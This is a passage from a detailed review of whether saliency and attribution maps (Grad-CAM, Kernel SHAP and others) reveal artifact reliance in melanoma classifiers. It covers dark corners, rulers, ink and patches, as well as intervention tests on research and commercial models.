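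It is less certain that the corners caused it. Rescaling can make a weak Grad-CAM map look vivid, so Model 2 may simply have failed to detect the lesion's warning signs, leaving the corners as the brightest area on the map. The method itself may also be at fault. On HAM10000 images, Attia and Mukherjee found that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. They attribute this to its strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges, which dark corners can have too. However, they did not test whether their classifier was using the ruler, and the randomisation check makes it unlikely that Grad-CAM was only tracing edges in Young's models.

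Kernel SHAP provides somewhat better evidence. If it gave the corners large values, hiding them changed Model 2's output, at least on artificial, partly masked images. A real effect is also more likely because two such different methods both highlighted the corners.

Young and colleagues did not take the obvious next step of brightening or cropping the corners to see whether Model 2 would then classify the image as melanoma instead. But they published their code and all 30 trained models, so someone else could still run this test.

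#### Would dark corners suggest a naevus?

Model 2 mistook the lesion for a naevus, which is unexpected because dark corners are more common in melanoma images. In *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, Pewton and Yap (2022) inspected 9,810 ISIC images, half of them melanomas, and found dark corners in 2,062 of the melanoma images (42%) and 569 of the others (12%). A model that learned this pattern would treat dark corners as evidence for melanoma.

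HAM10000 is only one part of the ISIC archive, and the pattern in it could be reversed if its MoleMax images, which are nearly all benign, have dark corners more often than its other images. No one seems to have published the count, but it should be easy to get because the dark-corner masks that Wegley and colleagues released for ISIC 2019 also cover the HAM10000 images.

The corners may also have raised Model 2's melanoma score, but something else outweighed them. Young and colleagues don't specify whether the Grad-CAM map was for melanoma or naevus. If it was for melanoma, the bright corners pushed Model 2 towards the right answer. The red and green in the Kernel SHAP map could show whether the corners raised or lowered the melanoma score, but the researchers don't discuss the corners' colour.

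#### Reliance without a learned correlation

Even if the dark corners caused the error, Model 2 may not have learned to associate them with a diagnosis. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a network related to Inception on 5,512 images without dark corners, then tested it on 4,124 images that all had them.

When the dark area covered about half the image or more, the network classified almost every image as melanoma, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 1%. After the researchers filled in the dark area with colours from its surroundings, specificity rose to 50%, but sensitivity fell to 72%. The dark border therefore caused many of the false alarms. The network could not have learned to link dark corners with melanoma, because its training images had none. It may have treated the border as very dark pigment, which some melanomas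 have.

Grad-CAM highlighted the corners for this network too. Pewton and colleagues measured the maps' average brightness inside and outside the dark area, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. The maps were 48 points brighter inside large dark areas than outside them. The difference was 41 points for medium areas and less than 1 point for small ones.

A map that highlights dark corners therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned a correlation from its training images, as Young and colleagues believed, or it may be reacting badly to something it rarely or never saw in training. Someone who assumed the first explanation might try to fix the model by removing every image with dark corners from the training set, but Pewton's network was trained without such images and still failed badly.

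### How often did the models use irrelevant features?

The paper doesn't report how often the models relied on irrelevant features. The researchers write that "several images" suggested a spurious correlation and that the models "occasionally" gave importance to such features, but they give no count. With 30 models and 400 test images, there are 12,000 combinations of model and image, and they describe one in detail. A dramatic example is easy to find among that many, so it doesn't show whether the problem affects one prediction in ten or one in a thousand.

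They acknowledge that most of the maps, at the resolution they used, did not clearly show anything clinically meaningful. That would have made a count difficult, because someone would have had to decide whether each vague patch of colour lay on the lesion, on a hair or on the surrounding skin. Pewton's brightness measure avoids that judgement for dark corners, and running it on the 30 published models would give at least a rough frequency.

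Young and colleagues accept that a map centred on the lesion proves little, but they suggest that a doctor could ignore a prediction if its map clearly highlights an irrelevant part of the image. This would also avoid inspecting thousands of maps in advance, which they consider impractical for large test sets.

The rule is sensible and would have caught Model 2's mistake. Whether it would work in a clinic depends on how often Model 2 also highlighted the corners in images it classified correctly, which the paper doesn't report. The maps would be a useful warning if this happened mainly when the model was wrong, but the rule would discard many good predictions if it also happened often when the model was right. The researchers could have counted these cases, since they had the predictions, the correct labels and the means to make the maps.

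### What made the models differ?

All 30 models share one basic architecture, so the architecture can't explain why Model 1 and Model 2 disagreed. At most, the models differ in layout by the size of the added dense layer. Their other differences come from the images in their training subsets, their hyperparameters, and chance events during training, such as which outputs dropout switched off.

The study can't separate these causes, because the subset and the settings both varied between models. With 30 models and 15 subsets, there were on average two models per subset, so the researchers could have checked whether models trained on the same images had more similar maps than models trained on different ones, but they didn't report doing so. Their results also give no reason to think that Inception is more or less prone to using dark corners than any other network. They suggested including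 the architecture in a future search, which could test this.

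## Do the maps show what the model really uses?

An attribution map can fail in three ways. It may barely depend on the model. It may depend on the model but misrepresent how the model computes its score. Or it may be accurate but not help anyone notice a fault they weren't already looking for. Researchers have tested for each failure separately, and a method that does well on one test can do badly on another.

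### Does the map depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for saliency maps (another name for attribution maps) in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The model randomisation test, which Young and colleagues later used, checks whether the map changes when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. In 17 steps, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact.

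The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail, also failed. Researchers studying skin images could easily be misled by this method, because its sharper maps look like the obvious remedy for Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

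#### Why a useless map can look convincing

Maps that don't depend on the model's weights can still look sensible because they trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues compared several methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Some of the results were strikingly similar.

They explain this with a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive response. On an evenly coloured patch of skin, the filter responds the same way everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but it changes where the brightness changes, such as at the rim of a mole. Even a filter of random numbers can therefore produce a map that outlines the mole's border, where doctors look for signs of melanoma.

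#### How good are the tests?

The result depends partly on how you compare the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the model's weights were randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the image's pixel values. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, so a rank correlation that accounted for sign fell to about zero almost immediately.

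The evidence that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test is also mixed. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare Inception v3 maps from before and after randomisation, Grad-CAM scored close to the two methods that failed. Young and colleagues used SSIM in their randomisation check. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often largely blank, which may keep their SSIM high even when the highlighted area moves.

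A saliency method can pass these tests on one task and fail them on another. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the tests on an Inception v3 model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with an AUC of 98%. They measured how well each map overlapped with boxes drawn around the abnormality. Grad-CAM's overlap fell sharply when they randomised the model's weights, as it should. The plain gradient map's overlap did not fall significantly, although that method had passed the tests in 2018.

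*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn. It also suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, a map might change because of this noise rather than because it reflected what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with two ways of drawing the weights, so the choice of method doesn't always affect the result.

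A bigger limitation is that passing the test proves very little. A method that turned the weights into meaningless static would pass, since new weights would give new static. Grad-CAM passes despite the averaging error that Draelos and Carin identified. Failing is much more informative, because a map that stays the same after the model's weights are randomized can't help show what the model learned.

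### Does the map reflect the model's computation?

Kernel SHAP's mathematical guarantees don't settle whether its maps show what the model really uses. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two of these guarantees have a drawback. The first, completeness, means that the values add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. The second, a form of linearity, means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

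The researchers ask whether someone who sees only the attribution values can tell how the score responds when one feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. They treat this as a diagnostic test. Sensitivity and specificity here are the rates of correct answers that the user can count on whichever model lies behind the map. For every complete and linear method, they prove that:

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

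Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, which already reaches this limit. So the map guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Suppose, for example, that a photograph has half-dark corners and the fill-in value makes them fully bright. For simplicity, suppose also that only the corners affect the score.

| | Score with bright corners (fill-in) | Slightly brighter than photographed | As photographed | Slightly darker | Shapley value of the corners |
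|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model E | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model F | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Models D and E get the same value, although only Model E responds to a slight change in the corners. Model F gets a higher value than Model E, although a slight change there doesn't affect it. The Shapley value compares the photograph with the fill-in, so it doesn't measure how the model responds to changes in between.

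The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the photograph and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by changing its function elsewhere. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes near the photograph, and that the models are flexible enough to be changed in this way, which ordinary neural networks are.

#### What the theorem means for finding artifacts

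The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading models exist but not that training usually produces them. In an average-case analysis of one very simple family of models, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the true direction of the effect between 25% and 50% of the time, which is a high error rate but better than chance.

The theorem is also about small changes, whereas removing an artifact is usually a large one. If the fill-in shows fully bright corners, Model F's value of 0.2 is the right answer to whether fully bright corners would change the score. So the result doesn't rule out using Kernel SHAP to look for dark corners.

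Unfortunately, even this larger question can get a wrong answer once the corners interact with the lesion. Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

| Visible regions | Melanoma score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Corners | 0.4 |
| Lesion | 0.7 |
| Lesion and corners | 0.4 |

Adding the corners before the lesion raises the score by 0.3, and adding them after it lowers the score by 0.3, so their Shapley value is 0 and the map leaves them blank. But hiding the corners in the real photograph would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, the corners therefore cause the classifier to miss a melanoma. Running the classifier once more with the corners hidden would reveal this.

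Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that kind of direct check. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and there is a limit on how steeply the model's score can change. If changing those pixels by 5% moves the score by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs of the model would be enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

They also ran experiments on three collections of small images, such as handwritten digits, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at identifying which pixels a network was sensitive to, as did plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiments changed only one pixel at a time, so they tell us little about skin images, where an artifact covers hundreds or thousands of pixels.

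The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its maps don't add up to the score. Grad-CAM has no comparable guarantee, so falling outside the theorem isn't an advantage.

#### When methods disagree

Different methods give different maps of the same prediction, so the maps can't all be complete accounts of what the classifier used. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, applied five methods to one melanoma classifier. Eigen-CAM tended to mark a rectangle over the middle of the lesion, Score-CAM marked a few small areas, and LIME divided the lesion into patches. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since LIME shows evidence against a diagnosis and Grad-CAM leaves it out, but a doctor can't tell from the pictures whether it is.

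A method can also fail to distinguish between diagnoses. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made maps for the most likely and second most likely labels of each picture and tested whether the top 5% of pixels in the two maps typically overlapped by less than half. For Grad-CAM, the overlap was not significantly below half on three of four networks trained on everyday photographs. It was significantly below half on the fourth, DenseNet-201, but not when they took the map from a different late layer.

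The same lesion may contain evidence for both melanoma and a naevus, in which case the maps for the two diagnoses should overlap. But if the maps are nearly identical, they can't explain why the classifier chose one diagnosis over the other.

A common way to test which map is correct is to hide the highlighted pixels and measure how far the model's confidence falls. When Williamson and colleagues did this on a ResNet-50, the average fall was between 13.4 and 14.1 percentage points for all six methods they compared. These included Score-CAM, which had distinguished between the two labels on this network, and Grad-CAM, which had not. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

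### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Nobody knows which features an ordinary classifier uses, so there is nothing to check the maps against. Researchers therefore plant a spurious cue in the training images and confirm that the model relies on it, which gives them a known feature to look for in the maps.

The early results were encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN on images of birds pasted onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest. The model then classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared its maps with those expected from a model that used only the background. The similarity (SSIM) was high for all 15 methods, ranging from 0.78 for Kernel SHAP to 0.98.

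The researchers in that experiment knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared with only one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched.

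They tested four gradient-based methods but neither Grad-CAM nor SHAP. These are the SSIM scores for the plain gradient with the hospital tag, where the "ideal map" highlights the tag and nothing else:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
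| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The top row shows that the maps tend to highlight the tag when the model uses it. In the row below, the sound model's maps resembled the ideal map almost as closely, and for dogs more closely, even though that model ignored the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little basis for deciding which model was faulty.

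These figures may exaggerate the problem. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any mostly blank map would have a fairly high SSIM with it. That would make the scores in the two rows more similar than the highlighted areas are.

The bottom row simulates a developer who has no tagged images to inspect. The researchers conclude that this developer wouldn't discover the fault from the maps. The scores are low, so the two models' maps looked rather different, but a developer usually has one model and no sound version to compare it with. Young and colleagues also found that maps differ between models with the same AUC. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the cue was present.

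*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a common scale for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

#### A test that included Grad-CAM and SHAP

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran the experiment most relevant to choosing between Grad-CAM and SHAP. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added one of three artifacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images that showed the disease. The artifacts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images had the same artifact in the same proportion. The AUC rose as the artifact became more common and was almost perfect at 100%, so a developer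 who looked only at the AUC would have preferred the worst model.

The researchers then selected up to 100 test images for each evaluation. In each image, adding or removing the artifact changed the model's diagnosis, so the model certainly depended on it. They measured what share of the artifact's pixels fell within the top 10% of the map. A map of random noise would score about 10%, and a perfect map would score 100% if the artifact was small enough to fit within that top 10%. They also checked whether the map changed when the artifact did.

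SHAP performed best of the five methods Sun and colleagues applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images contained the artifact. The researchers therefore recommend SHAP for checking an existing classifier for spurious cues. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its diagnosis on maps that people can inspect, gave the most balanced results overall.

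SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the thin lines. The researchers think this is because a small, compact tag is more likely to fit inside the regions that SHAP hides. This suggests that, on skin, SHAP would find a coloured patch more easily than scattered hairs. However, they used SHAP's partition explainer, which repeatedly divides the image into smaller areas, rather than Kernel SHAP, which might do better with regions that follow the hairs.

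This result is more compatible with the 2022 findings than it seems. Sun and colleagues knew where the artifact was and scored the maps at that spot. They showed that SHAP can confirm a suspicion, but they did not test whether someone without a suspicion would form one.

#### What people do with the maps

The studies with human participants are less encouraging than the ones with scores. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identified dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a model that relied on the background, the median rating was 2 with plain gradients and with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image), and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't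 highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues.

| Median rating of the faulty model | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
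| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The maps made people somewhat less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. A warning didn't help the people who had maps, only those who saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". This is probably because a score beside the word "tag" needs much less interpretation than a patch of colour.

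Maps don't seem to give people a good understanding of a sound model's behaviour either. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a CNN would recognise a cat or a horse in new pictures. They were right 60.7% of the time if they had seen maps of similar pictures and 55.1% if they hadn't. With 14 pictures each, that is less than one extra correct answer per person. The study's maps came from another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, so Grad-CAM or SHAP might do better or worse.

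### Do the maps agree with dermatologists?

The most favourable evidence on melanoma comes from Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues. Two dermatologists graded 100 melanomas from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and border irregularity, then graded each map on the same scale without knowing which method had produced it. The researchers counted identical grades for a melanoma and its map as total agreement, and grades one step apart as partial agreement. For colour, the dermatologists instead judged how well the map's bright areas matched the abnormal colours.

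| | Total agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 53.6% | 6.4% |
| LIME | 35.6% | 54.2% | 10.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 51.4% | 12.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 54.4% | 15.4% |

Grad-CAM came out on top, with total or partial agreement in 93.6% of the comparisons, and both dermatologists ranked it among their two favourites.

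That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because on a scale from 0 to 2, a map that always got a grade of 1 would never be more than one step away and would score 100%. Total agreement is a stricter measure, but a grade picked at random would still match a third of the time. Grad-CAM's total agreement was 32.6% for borders, about what random grades would give, and 52.5% for asymmetry. LIME reached 57.5% for asymmetry, but the researchers suspect a coincidence, because LIME's patchy maps are nearly always asymmetrical and so are most melanomas.

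The study also tested the maps under easy conditions. The researchers had removed most of the background before classification, so the classifier had few artifacts around the lesion to use. They included only melanomas that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. Both dermatologists also co-wrote the paper. We can't tell from this study how the maps look when the classifier is wrong, which is when a doctor would most need them.

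Even a map that highlights exactly the right region wouldn't prove that the classifier interprets the evidence as a dermatologist would, because the map shows only where that evidence is. For example, a classifier could treat an even pigment network as a sign of melanoma, when it usually suggests a benign lesion, and its map would still highlight the right place. Some spurious cues, such as a colour tint from the camera, also lie on the lesion, so a classifier could rely on them while its map stayed inside the lesion's border.

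### Is a map that misses the lesion a useful warning?

A map that highlights a ruler or a dark corner seems more informative, because a classifier has few good medical reasons to use either. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues repeat Young and colleagues' suggestion that doctors could ignore a prediction with such a map. The argument is sound but limited, and Sun and colleagues' SHAP results support it.

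But suppose that 50 of 1,000 predictions depend on an artifact, and that the maps highlight an artifact for 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The doctor would see 230 warnings, of which only 40 would be real. Ignoring all 230 predictions would mean discarding 190 that don't depend on an artifact, and the doctor would still rely on ten that do. The 20% rate is invented, but the maps of sound models in the 2022 study suggest that false alarms could be common, at least for gradient-based methods. It therefore seems wiser to treat a warning as a reason to test the classifier than as a reason to discard the prediction.

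*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) builds on computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that people looking at a highlighted area tend to assume it contains a relevant feature, and that the AI relied on that feature and nothing else. Chanda and colleagues consider this bias acceptable for a developer checking for spurious cues, but not for a doctor deciding about a patient.

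### What do explanations do to doctors?

Chanda and colleagues therefore built a classifier that names the dermoscopic features behind its diagnosis and marks where they are. Fourteen dermatologists had labelled these features in the images. In the reader study, 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology trainees, diagnosed melanomas and naevi first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis alone, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

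The AI's diagnosis made the participants more accurate. To the researchers' surprise, adding the explanation did not improve accuracy further by a statistically significant amount, but it did raise the participants' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. The explanation may also have made the most experienced users of dermoscopy more accurate, but there were too few of them to be sure.

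The explanations came in the last phase, so some of the extra confidence could reflect practice. Even if the explanations did raise confidence, that isn't obviously a benefit, because a doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will be harder to talk out of a mistake. Developers nonetheless often present maps as a way to win over sceptical doctors, as *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cino, Distante and colleagues, 2025) does with Grad-CAM.

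Participants also trusted the system more when its explanation overlapped more with the features they had picked out themselves. That is reasonable when the doctor and the classifier are both right, but if a harmless-looking melanoma misleads them both, a matching explanation would reassure the doctor about a wrong diagnosis.

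## How can one prove that a classifier depends on an artifact?

The most direct way is an intervention test, in which one adds or removes the artifact without changing the lesion and measures how much the classifier's output changes. For example, someone could brighten the dark corners in the melanoma image that Young and colleagues' Model 2 classified as a naevus. If the melanoma score rose from 0.4% to 90%, the corners would be the obvious cause.

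This wouldn't quite be proof, because editing a picture can also leave a visible edge or an unnatural texture. The test therefore needs a control edit, such as repainting an equally large area of plain skin. If the score then stays near 0.4%, the corners caused the jump to 90%. If it jumps to 90% again, the classifier is reacting to the editing.

Kernel SHAP also hides parts of an image and compares the classifier's scores, but it averages over many heavily masked copies. An intervention test changes one thing in an otherwise intact image, which is much closer to the real difference between clinic photos taken with and without a ruler beside the mole.

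### Removing and inserting coloured patches

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested coloured patches in both directions. They collected 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the ISIC archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones, so in this collection a patch guaranteed that the lesion was harmless. (The researchers describe the patches as colour calibration charts, not dressings, but this makes no difference to the test.)

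The researchers took a pretrained VGG-16, adjusted only its final classification layers, and counted a lesion as malignant if its score was above 40%. They also trained a second copy after removing the patches from all the training images.

To remove a patch, the researchers used inpainting, in which another neural network fills a hole in a picture with plausible pixels. They fine-tuned this network only on images without patches, so that it would fill the holes with skin. They already had masks showing where the patches were, but some left a rim of colour uncovered. The inpainting network might have used that rim to restore the patch, so they enlarged the masks before inpainting.

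For the opposite test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded pictures where the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

| Test images | Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch removed | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
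| Malignant | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch inserted | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Removing the patches raised the original model's false alarms on these images from about 1 in 1,000 to 212 in 1,000. The malignancy score rose for 99.7% of the images, by an average of 27 percentage points. Most scores stayed below the cut-off, so the model must also have used other evidence that these lesions were benign.

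Inserting a patch was far more damaging. The model detected 320 of the 361 malignant lesions without a patch but only 69 with one, a 78% drop. The removal test understated this danger because it used only benign lesions, many of which look harmless even without a patch. If possible, an intervention test should therefore include the combination missing from the training data, in this case a cancer with a patch beside it.

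The patches had also made the model look better than it was. Its specificity was 75.0% on the full test set but only 53.7% on the images without patches, where it wrongly flagged nearly half of the benign lesions.

#### Did the editing cause the change?

As a control, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random ellipses in images that had never contained a patch. If the model treated inpainted skin as a sign of malignancy, the scores should have risen. They mostly stayed about the same or fell slightly, and sensitivity dropped from 90.2% to 87.0%. Inpainting therefore can't explain why removing the patches raised the scores.

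A few control images did show large drops. In many of them, the ellipse covered part of the lesion. In some others it covered a ruler, which suggests that the model also treated rulers as a sign of cancer. The researchers didn't follow this up, but it shows how a control can reveal another possible artifact.

The patch-insertion test needed a different control, since a patch might hide something useful in the skin beneath it. The researchers inpainted exactly the area each patch had covered in the same malignant images. The scores didn't drop sharply this time, so the patches themselves had caused the earlier drops.

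#### Why did the retrained model still miss cancers?

After the model was retrained on images without patches, removing patches from test images had almost no effect, but inserting them still cut sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. This is surprising, because the model couldn't have learned in training that patches indicate a benign lesion.

Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches made the model's output unreliable because they were too unfamiliar. Pewton and colleagues' network had a similar problem with large dark corners. The way Nauta's team trained its model may have contributed. The team left the pretrained filters unchanged, so a vividly coloured patch could still produce strong responses, and the new training images included no examples from which the final layers could learn to handle them.

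They also considered whether the retrained model had learned a new shortcut in place of the old one. Only benign training images contained inpainted patches, so the model could have learned to treat traces of inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion. They found little evidence of this. However, random inpainting lowered the retrained model's sensitivity from 86.8% to 79.3%, more than twice the drop for the original model, so the retrained model may have learned a weak version of this cue. That wouldn't directly explain the missed cancers, because the inserted patches contained no inpainted skin.

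Comparing the two models helps separate learned reliance on patches from a reaction to an unfamiliar object. Inserting a patch changed the diagnosis in 69.5% of images for the original model and 33.5% for the retrained one. As a rough estimate, about half of the original effect came from having patches in the training data. Testing only the original model would have shown that patches change its diagnoses, but not that it had learned to associate them with harmless lesions.

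*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses a similar comparison but makes the patch appear gradually. Inside the outline of the patch, it mixes the original image $I$ with the patch $P$:

$$I_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha P$$

The experiment blends five patches into each of ten melanoma images that both a biased and an unbiased network classify correctly. The opacity $\alpha$ of a patch ranges from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). Varying it gives a curve for each network instead of a single before-and-after difference, and the curve can show, for instance, whether a faint patch is enough to change the diagnosis.

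#### What else was in those pictures?

The benign images that had contained patches were unusually easy to classify even without them. The retrained model's specificity was 99.3% on these images and 58.6% on the other benign ones. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches happened to be in pictures of more obviously benign lesions. The pictures could also share another irrelevant feature, such as the colours a particular camera produces. The patch test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changes only the patch.

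### Ink, rulers and dark corners in commercial classifiers

Nauta and colleagues trained their model for the experiment. Dermatology researchers in Germany have run similar tests on classifiers already on the market. Each lesion appears with and without the artifact, so differences between lesions can't explain a change in the results.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 naevi and 23 melanomas, each with and without purple ink on the skin. Because the ink was real, the images needed no digital editing, but two photographs of the same lesion can still differ slightly in lighting or position.

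In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added rulers (scale bars) from six sets to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 naevi and 23 melanomas. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market‐approved neural network* (2021), Sies, Winkler and colleagues added small, medium and large dark corners to pictures of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions. Both 2021 studies tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier.

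| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 92.2% |
| No scale bar | 87.0% | 87.9% | 95.3% |
| Scale bars, depending on the design | 87.0% to 95.7% | 0% to 43.9% with four of the six | 52.0% and 84.8% with the two that lowered it significantly |
| No dark corners | 90.0% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Large dark corners | 96.7% | 87.9% | 96.2% |

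Ink, scale bars and dark corners all led to more false alarms. Ink increased the number of naevi flagged as melanomas from 17 to 58, and at least one scale bar made the classifier flag all 107 naevi. Sensitivity didn't change significantly with the scale bars or dark corners. The ink study included too few melanomas for a small change in sensitivity to be measured reliably.

The ink study suggests that markings may have been more common in the melanoma training images. That would explain why the scores rose, but the test only establishes that ink raised them. As with Nauta's retrained model, some of the effect could come from using images unlike those in the training set.

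#### A small change in AUC can hide a large effect

Large dark corners increased false alarms from 6 to 21 but left the AUC almost unchanged. This can happen if an artifact raises every lesion's score by a similar amount. Adding 3 to every logit doesn't change the order of the lesions, so the AUC stays the same. But the predicted probability of melanoma for a naevus with a logit of −2 would rise from 12% to 73%, which is above the study's cut-off of 50%.

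If every photograph had the artifact, a higher cut-off could correct for the raised melanoma scores. In a clinic where only some photographs have it, a naevus with the artifact could score higher than a melanoma without it. An intervention test should therefore count how many diagnoses change at the cut-off that doctors use.

#### Cropping changes more than the ink

In the 2019 study, cropping the marked photographs to the lesion reduced false alarms to 3, compared with 17 for the unmarked photographs. Cropping must therefore have helped in some way beyond removing the ink, perhaps by removing other distractions or making the lesion larger in the image.

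The classifier raised 41 more false alarms on the marked photographs than on the unmarked ones, and 55 more than on the cropped ones. Comparing only the marked and cropped photographs would therefore have overstated the ink's effect. Cropping may be a good practical remedy, but it is a poor test of the ink's effect because it changes several things at once.

#### One ruler isn't every ruler

Two of the six scale bars didn't significantly lower specificity, which suggests that pasting an object onto the picture wasn't enough by itself to cause the false alarms. If Winkler and colleagues had tested only one of those two designs, they might have wrongly concluded that the classifier ignored rulers.

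The size of the artifact also matters. Sies and colleagues found that the classifier performed about as well with small and medium dark corners as with none. An intervention test therefore needs several versions of the artifact, preferably those the clinic's own equipment produces.

### Testing for many artifacts at once

Editing images to test for every possible artifact is slow, so some researchers look for signs of artifacts inside the network. One popular tool is the linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict from the numbers in one layer whether an image contains, say, a ruler. Another is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's numbers associated with a concept. The TCAV scores in the previous section are based on CAVs.

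#### Why probes can accuse an innocent model

A probe can detect from a layer's activations whether an image contains a ruler, even if the classifier doesn't use rulers. Suppose a classifier uses only the lesion and gives high scores to 80 of 100 melanomas and 20 of 100 naevi. In the images used for the audit, 90% of the melanomas have a ruler and none of the naevi do. Among the melanomas, the score is unrelated to whether there is a ruler.

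| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 80 | 20 |
| Naevi | 20 | 80 |
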